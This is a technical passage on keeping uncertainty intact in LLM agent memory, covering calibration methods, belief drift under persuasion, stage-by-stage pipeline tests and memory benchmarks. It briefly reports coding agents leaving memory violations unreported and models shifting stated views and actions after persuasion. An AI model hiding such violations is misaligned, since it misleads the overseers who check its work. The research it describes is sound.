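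Zhang and colleagues tested the two processes separately on ALFWorld's household tasks and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The last column is the expected calibration error of the confidence at the final step.

| Version | ALFWorld, tasks completed | WebShop, tasks completed | ALFWorld, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% | 0.306 |
| Confidence and reasons in memory | 65.7% | 31.4% | 0.109 |
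| Reflection only | 72.9% | 38.6% | 0.205 |
| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% | 0.174 |

Keeping the doubts in memory made the agent much better calibrated but only slightly more successful. Reflection did more for success, and adding it to the memory gave back some of the calibration. One reason may be that reflection often raised confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, so the model sometimes talked itself into a bad plan. On balance it still helped. The full framework rescued 14.3% of ALFWorld tasks and spoiled 3.6%. (The paper gives these as shares of the ordinary agent's failures and successes, but only shares of all tasks match the gain of 10.7 points.)

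The paper also compares three ways of summarising confidence over a run. For the ordinary agent on ALFWorld, the last step's confidence separated success from failure with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the average and 0.67 for the minimum. This seems to contradict the server booking example, where the minimum gave a better warning than the other two. Feedback probably explains the difference. In ALFWorld, an agent that looks for a mug in the wrong cupboard finds out at once, so an early doubt often stops mattering and the last step's confidence reflects how the task went. An agent that books a deployment on the wrong date doesn't find out until the day arrives. The minimum is therefore more useful when the environment doesn't reveal mistakes.

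### The methods on the same four steps

The next table applies the methods to the four steps above, taking each step's own uncertainty as one minus its confidence. The scales differ from row to row, so only values in the same row can be compared.

| Method | Booking depends on step 2 | Step 2 was a side search |
|---|---|---|
| Average uncertainty | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| SAUP with equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 |
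| UProp, simplified | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| RUPA, at the last step | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Dual-process framework | Reflects at step 2 | Reflects at step 2 |

The UProp row adds the uncertainty of all earlier steps to that of the last. The RUPA row uses the published strengths, treats all types of link as equally informative, and leaves out the term for drifting from the task. In the first column, step 3 builds on step 2, and step 4 builds on both. In the second column, steps 3 and 4 build on step 1 and have only the weak link to the step directly before them.

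Only RUPA distinguishes the two cases, and only if its software finds the right links. SAUP could distinguish them through its weights, but these increase as the text gets further from the question. An entry that gives a date for the test server is on topic, so the weak step may get a low weight. The dual-process framework wastes some effort on a side search, but it catches the problem before the agent books anything.

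None of these methods can make up for a hedge that the memory has lost. If the model gives step 2 a confidence of 0.95 because the entry has no hedge, the product of the four confidences is 0.89, the dual-process framework doesn't trigger reflection, and the agent makes the booking. Where a measured probability exists, it should replace the model's own figure, as with single claims.

### Learning from past judgements

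A confidence score can also draw on how similar actions turned out before. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic Experience Bank*, give this job to a critic, a second model that estimates before each action whether it will advance the task. The method works in four steps:

1. The critic receives the task, the current state, the history and the proposed action, along with similar past actions. Some of these were productive and some were not.
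2. It gives a confidence between 0 and 1, and the agent acts.
3. When the task is over, a model that can see all the results votes several times on whether each step was productive. The majority decides.
4. The software stores the step, its result, this verdict and the critic's original confidence. It also marks whether the critic had been right.

The last item shows the critic where it was overconfident before. The bank needs no training, and it needs no answer key because a model supplies the verdicts. Zeng and colleagues tested it with three critic models on three benchmarks of web, phone and command-line tasks. It gave the best calibration error, Brier score and ranking in all nine combinations of critic and benchmark. Its calibration error was up to 54% lower than that of the best alternative without training, though the typical gain was smaller. This is encouraging evidence that a memory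 of past judgements improves calibration.

The loop with the broken tool can still occur in this design, because only actions that the agent carried out enter the bank. If the agent skips every action with a low score, a few early failures can keep the score low, with no later success to raise it. The published procedure also only adds records, so a failure remains a precedent even after someone repairs the tool. Occasional retests and a date on each record would help with both problems. The critic also receives equal numbers of productive and unproductive examples when enough exist, so the examples don't show the usual success rate. Storing the counts as well would be a simple addition.

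### Beliefs that shift as the context grows

An agent's judgement can drift even if no single step goes wrong. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their view on a question, gave them a task, and then asked again. In two tasks, the model debated another model or faced ten rounds of one-sided persuasion, on moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. In the other two, it read long political texts or researched political topics online. The table shows how often its stated view changed.

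| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |

The first two columns use different questions from the last two, so comparing them doesn't show that debate is more powerful than reading. The smallest changes may also be partly ordinary variation between two answers. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Most of the questions have no agreed answer, so a changed view isn't necessarily a worse one.

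The models' actions changed as well as their stated views, sometimes more often. After research, GPT-5 changed its stated view in 1.7% of cases but its choice of action in 9.9%. The cause of the changes was also hard to locate. Grok 4 changed its view in 90% of cases after reading a selection of conservative texts, and still did so in 83% to 90% of cases when up to 200 of the most relevant sentences were hidden. A filter that removes the passages closest to the topic would therefore not have prevented the shift.

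Geng and colleagues measured views immediately after each task and did not establish how long the changes last. Memory could make them last longer. If an agent saves its conclusion at the end of a long argument, the entry stays in the store after the argument has left the context window, and a later session has no access to what produced it. Research changed stated views less than reading did, and the researchers note that their research agent kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts. It may help to have the model judge an important claim again in a fresh context, with only the evidence for it, before storing the verdict, but these experiments did not test this.

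### From one session to the next

The experiments cover different stretches of an agent's life:

| Method | Main requirement | What carries over in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| SAUP | Word probabilities and labelled runs | Nothing after a question |
| UProp | Word probabilities and about 100 samples per step | Nothing after a task |
| RUPA | Word probabilities and a text-similarity model | Nothing after a task |
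| Dual-process framework | A model that can state its confidence | Nothing after a task |
| Critic Experience Bank | A critic call per step and several votes per task | Judged steps from earlier tasks |

So only the Critic Experience Bank has been tested with a memory that outlasts a task, and that memory holds judgements about actions rather than facts. None of these tests examines what happens when an agent stores a doubtful fact in one session and relies on it in a later one.

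The gap matters because a session can end between the weak step and the action. If the agent concludes on 12 May that it can deploy on 2 June and stores only that, the agent that books on 28 May retrieves a single entry, without the four steps, their scores or the links that RUPA would follow. The agent should therefore store the conclusion with the weakest step it depends on: "Deploy on 2 June, if the test server moves on 1 June (rumour from an unnamed person, 12 May, not confirmed)." The later session can then treat the date as an uncertain step in its own reasoning and check it before booking.

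## Testing a memory system stage by stage

On 28 May an agent books the deployment for 2 June without asking operations, although the developer had written "probably". The booking doesn't show which part of the system to repair. Extraction may have dropped the word, a merge may have removed it later, or the reader model may have received the hedge and booked anyway. A good outcome is also ambiguous. If the agent asks operations, the hedge may have prompted the question, or the search may have found nothing about the move.

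### Preparing the claims and saving the text

A developer can locate the loss in four steps:

1. **Write the claims.** Each one concerns a different invented server, person or project, and the developer decides in advance whether it is true and how well supported it is. Every rumour needs a twin, a similar claim that operations has confirmed, so that the test also counts needless questions. The hedges should vary ("probably", "I heard", "not confirmed yet"), because models react differently to them.
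2. **Run the system and save the text at every boundary.** This means the message, the entry, the entry after each merge or summary, the exact text that reaches the reader model, and the model's reply and tool calls.
3. **Score truth and standing separately.** For truth, check that the text still gives the server and date from the message, and look up in the answer key whether the claim is true. For standing, check whether the text still shows how well supported the claim was. "The test server moves on 1 June" may be true and have lost its standing, while "the test server probably moves on 1 July" has kept the hedge on a wrong date.
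4. **Replace one stage with a perfect version.** Run the later stages again on its output and count how many decisions change.

Some products make the second step difficult. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) could not score Zep's extraction in *HaluMem*, a benchmark of errors in memory systems, because they found no way to list all the entries from one session. For Memobase, another memory product, they had to read the entries directly from its database. Before choosing a product, it is worth checking whether it can export all the entries from a session.

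### A test of 200 hedged claims

Suppose a developer runs 200 rumours through a system and gets these invented counts. For simplicity, every claim that survives still has the right server and date.

| Where the developer saved the text | Claim with hedge | Claim without hedge | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Entries after extraction | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Entries after consolidation | 80 | 100 | 20 |
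| Search results | 64 | 80 | 56 |

The agent asks operations about 48 of the 64 hedged claims and all 56 claims for which the search found nothing. It makes bookings based on the other 96.

A score for content alone would be 90% after both extraction and consolidation, so it would not show that consolidation removed 20 hedges. Ding and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a summary loses an exact date or identifier but still scores well on overall recall.

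The loss at each stage should be a share of the hedges that reached it:

| Stage | Hedges received | Hedges lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Consolidation | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Retrieval | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Decision | 64 | 16 | 25% |

Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.24, which matches the 48 of the 200 hedges that led to a question. The raw count of 16 losses understates the effect of the decision stage, because only 64 hedges reached it. At the same rate, the agent would ignore 50 hedges if all 200 reached that stage.

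The final result looks much better than 24%, because the agent asked about 104 of the 200 rumours (52%). More than half of those questions came from empty search results. In 20 cases the search missed an unhedged entry in the store, which prevented a booking. A poor search can therefore hide errors made at an earlier stage.

The same test can measure the calibration of the stored entries, since the developer knows which claims are true. Suppose half of the rumours and 95% of the confirmed claims are true, and that after consolidation the store holds 280 unhedged entries, 100 from rumours and 180 from the original 200 confirmed claims. About 221 of these entries are true, or 79%, so a reader that assigns 95% confidence to every unhedged entry is overconfident by 16 points.

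### Replacing one stage at a time

For extraction, the perfect version is a set of entries that the developer writes by hand. For consolidation, it is the same entries left unmerged, and for retrieval, the right entry placed directly in the reader model's input. A short program that asks whenever an entry contains a hedge can replace the reader's decision. If every other stage keeps its rates, the example gives these results:

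| Perfect stage | Rumours booked without asking | Confirmed dates needlessly asked about |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 56 |
| Extraction | 64 | 40 |
| Consolidation | 84 | 56 |
| Retrieval | 120 | 20 |
| Decision | 80 | 56 |

Perfect retrieval raises bookings based on rumours from 96 to 120, because it finds the unhedged entries that the real search missed. It also cuts needless questions from 56 to 20, so better search is worth having, but only after the developer has repaired extraction.

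Lin, Zhu and colleagues warn that attributing a result to storage, retrieval or reading requires extra controls, because the stages interact. In the example, a perfect decision stage prevents only 16 bookings when the other stages are real, but 50 when they are perfect. A useful control is to run each real stage with perfect versions of the others. Tested this way, extraction causes 80 bookings on rumours, consolidation 40, the decision 50 and retrieval none. Retrieval causes none because the agent asks whenever the search finds nothing, so retrieval failures appear only among the confirmed dates.

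Mullick and Tüzün made this kind of replacement when they tested store summaries. Readers judged whether a store held an outdated or withdrawn entry, first from a summary based on the answer key and then from one based on metadata that the FR-Bank system wrote. The judgments were scored by AUROC.

| Reader | Summary from the answer key | Summary from FR-Bank's metadata |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.73 | 0.60 |
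| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Similarity lookup, no language model | 0.75 | 0.59 |

All three readers lost between 0.11 and 0.16, so the place to start is the writing of the metadata.

*MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), a benchmark, does something close to this for retrieval. It tests a model with the relevant conversation placed directly before the questions, and again with the parts of that conversation scattered through about 60,000 tokens of other dialogue. GPT-4.1 mini answered 88% of questions correctly in the first setting. In the second, it answered 85% correctly with a keyword search that returned whole sessions and 62% with one that returned single turns. Because the same model read the results, the drops of about 3 and 26 points can be attributed to the searches.

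### How many claims are enough

With 100 claims, a measured share near 50% has a 95% margin of about 10 points, since 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 0.098. The margin falls to about 7 points with 200 claims and 3.5 with 800. Later stages have wider margins because fewer hedges reach them. In the example, the true loss could be from 13% to 29% at consolidation, 13% to 30% at retrieval and 16% to 37% at the decision. The test clearly shows that extraction loses the largest share of hedges, but it can't rank the other three stages.

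Running 20 claims ten times each also produces 200 results, but they are not independent. If a model always drops "I heard" from a certain sentence, ten runs show the same failure ten times. If every claim gives the same result in all ten runs, the sample is equivalent to 20 claims run once each, and the margin is 22 points. If the correlation between runs of one claim is 0.5, ten runs count as 1.8 independent ones by the earlier formula for dependent reports. The sample is then equivalent to 36 claims, with a margin of 16 points.

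The remedy is to treat the claim as the unit. To get an interval, software draws claims at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each drawn claim together, recalculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Kwon used this method in *Explicit, Not Longer*, where each claim appeared in six pairs of notes. The first run, with ten claims, had also suggested that labelled fields helped some Claude models and not others, but that difference between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 disappeared with 60 claims.

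Claims can also share a user or a conversation. Mullick and Tüzün call a difference reliable only if it holds both when they resample single questions and when they resample whole invented users. A developer should also run the unchanged system twice, since some decisions will differ between runs.

### What existing benchmarks score

LoCoMo and LongMemEval, the benchmarks that memory developers quote most often in the work described so far, score a system mainly on its final answers. LoCoMo, by Maharana and colleagues (2024), tests question answering, event summaries and generated dialogue over conversations that span several months. According to Chen and colleagues, it has no explicit memory updates. LongMemEval, by Wu and colleagues, tests five abilities: extracting information, reasoning across sessions, reasoning about time, handling updated knowledge, and abstention. Its abstention questions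 are about things the user never mentioned, so they do not test whether an agent holds back on something the user mentioned only as a rumour.

*HaluMem* scores extraction, updating and answering separately. After each session, software exports the new entries and compares them with a list of what the system should have stored. The benchmark has 20 invented users, about 15,000 reference memories and 3,467 questions. It does not score retrieval alone, because Chen and colleagues focused on stages where a model's own text can introduce errors. These are results from the version with shorter conversations:

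| System | Reference memories extracted | Updates correct | Updates missed | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 62% | 37% | 67% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 26% | 74% | 53% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 16% | 82% | 54% |
| Memobase | 15% | 5% | 94% | 35% |
| Zep | – | 47% | 52% | 55% |

Zep, Supermemory and Mem0 scored within three points of one another on answers, although Zep made almost three times as many correct updates as Supermemory. Fewer than 2% of each system's updates were wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the systems are reliable, because most of the old entries were never extracted and so few updates could take place.

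In the version with longer conversations, one failure hid another. Mem0 extracted only 3% of the reference memories, yet 28% of the answers were correct. This is probably partly because 24% of the questions ask about details that nobody mentioned. The correct answer to those is that the information is unknown, which is easy to give when the memory store is almost empty.

*MemOps* includes questions about the steps behind an answer, such as which message triggered an update and which value it replaced. It also scores whether answers reuse deleted or outdated values and whether the required quotations support them. When the evidence was scattered, Qwen3.6-27B answered 79% of the questions correctly, but only 58% of its responses had the required support. If both figures cover the same questions, at least a fifth of its responses were correct without that support. *MemOps* relies on the model's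 responses for these judgments, whereas *HaluMem* inspects the memory entries themselves. *VitaBench* (2026) notes that *MemOps* also does not test which form of an entry to choose before the later questions are known.

Bhargava and Barrento (2026), in *MEMAUDIT*, score only the written store, before any retrieval or reading. Each test fixes a list of possible entries, their length, a storage limit and the pieces of evidence that later questions will need. The value of a store is

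F = Σ wᵣ × min(1, cᵣ)

where wᵣ is the importance of a piece of evidence and cᵣ is how fully the entries cover it, so a second copy adds nothing. The final score is F divided by the highest value that any store could reach within the limit. This is a fairer standard for consolidation than keeping everything, which a length limit may rule out.

The method can include hedges if the developer lists them as evidence. Suppose the limit is 14 words and there are two messages, the rumour about the test server and a confirmed date for the build server:

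| Possible entry | Words | Evidence covered |
|---|---|---|
| The test server moves 1 June | 6 | date |
| Unnamed person: test server probably moves 1 June | 8 | date, doubt |
| Operations: build server moves 3 June | 6 | date |

The second and third entries fit exactly and cover three pieces of evidence. A writer that stores the first and third entries covers only two, so it scores 0.67 if all the pieces have equal weight. If "doubt" were not on the list, both selections would score 1.

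Bhargava and Barrento ran similar synthetic tests on notes that an older fact no longer holds. Removing such notes from the possible entries reduced the best achievable value to between 52% and 82% of the full optimum, depending on the limit. A rule that always chose the entry with the most value per word kept none of the evidence about outdated facts at the three tightest limits. Such a rule would probably drop hedges too, since they add words without adding an answer.

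| Benchmark | What it scores | How it treats hedged claims |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Answers, summaries and generated dialogue | No separate score |
| LongMemEval | Answers, including abstention, and recall of evidence | No separate score |
| *HaluMem* | Extraction, updating and answers | Marks down an unneeded hedge, but has no rule for a lost one |
| *MemOps* | Memory operations, supporting quotations, deleted and old values, answers | Uses tentative values as wrong options |
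| *MEMAUDIT* | The written store | A developer can add the doubt as evidence |

None of the five benchmarks measures the calibration of stored entries. *Harness the Memory* (2026) similarly finds that each of the four benchmarks it uses tests only part of what a memory system has to do. For now, developers who want to know whether a memory store preserves uncertainty have to write their own test claims.

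### Errors in the scoring

The *HaluMem* entry in the last column comes from its scoring instructions. If the expected memory is definite and the stored entry contains "might" or "probably", the judge model should usually give one point out of two. The instructions don't cover the reverse case, in which the message was a rumour and the entry states it as fact. A developer who tuned a system on this score could end up rewarding the removal of hedges.

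Scoring with word lists has the opposite weakness of counting losses that did not happen. Kwon tried to locate the loss in ten sessions by checking two boundaries, from the source to a note and from the note to the stored memory. The program flagged the first boundary in nine sessions and the second in one, which implied that most of the loss happened when the notes were written. Reading the notes by hand suggested the opposite, since nine of the ten still contained a sign of doubt. Compression had often reworded a hedge, for example from "(unconfirmed)" to "pending confirmation", and the word-based scorer counted this as a loss. Kwon did not resolve where the loss occurred.

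Labelled fields also cause such a program to make mistakes. In another small test, every field was intact, but the program passed only five of ten memories with labelled fields and seven of ten in ordinary prose.

The code that reads a judge model's verdicts can bias a result. Kwon's judge had to reply in a fixed data format, but it tended to break the format when a memory contained two signs of doubt. The software then recorded these memories, which were the clearest successes, as failures. This affected 6% of the trials and inflated the advantage of labelled fields from 4.0 to 9.3 points. Saving every raw reply and counting unreadable ones separately makes such a fault visible.

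A judge from the same model family as the system may overlook the same words the system did. In *HaluMem*, GPT-4o both wrote the answers and scored them. In *MemOps*, GPT-4o judged several models including itself, and Hao and colleagues suspect that instability in its judgments helps explain why DeepSeek V4 Flash did slightly better with scattered evidence. *MemoSync* (2026), a tool for coding agents, reviews each retrieved memory after a task and reports whether the agent violated it, whether it shaped the work, or whether it had no visible effect. The review can find violations that the agent did not report, but it also needs an outside check because it runs in the same agent software.

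Kwon rescored 1,941 memories with a single judge, Haiku 4.5, and 98% of the verdicts agreed with the originals. But Haiku was still judging its own memories, and both judges were Claude models, so the agreement can't rule out a shared bias. A judge from another company and a set of human labels are better controls, but the set of human labels has to be large. On Kwon's 50 hand-labelled memories, replacing the model's verdicts with human ones changed the estimated benefit by only 0.3 points, but the interval for that change ran from −16 to +16 points, which is as far in each direction as the size of the benefit itself.

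If the developer knows how often a scorer errs, it is possible to correct the total. Let *h* be the share of surviving hedges that the scorer recognises, *f* the share of unhedged entries in which it wrongly finds a hedge, and *o* the share of entries it reports as hedged. The true share is then

s = (o − f)/(h − f)

With h = 0.80, f = 0.05 and o = 0.425, the true share of hedges kept is 50%. Both h and f must be measured on the system under test. Suppose a second system also keeps half of its hedges but rewords them, so that the scorer recognises only 50% of those kept. The measured share is then 27.5%, 15 points lower than for the first system, even though both keep half. The developer should label a sample from each system, and from each boundary, before comparing them.

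### One check for each stage

Storage needs the earlier test with changed facts. The other measures come from the saved texts of the rumours and their confirmed twins.

| Stage | Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Share of hedged messages whose entry keeps the claim and the hedge | A rumour and its confirmed twin produce the same entry |
| Consolidation | Share of hedges that survive each rewrite | The content score stays level while the standing score falls |
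| Storage | Share of changed facts for which the agent gives the old value | Entries have a creation date but no date of last confirmation |
| Retrieval | Share of stored hedged entries that the search returns | Perfect retrieval leads to more bookings on rumours |
| Decision | How much more often the agent asks about hedged entries than about confirmed ones | The agent asks about both equally often |
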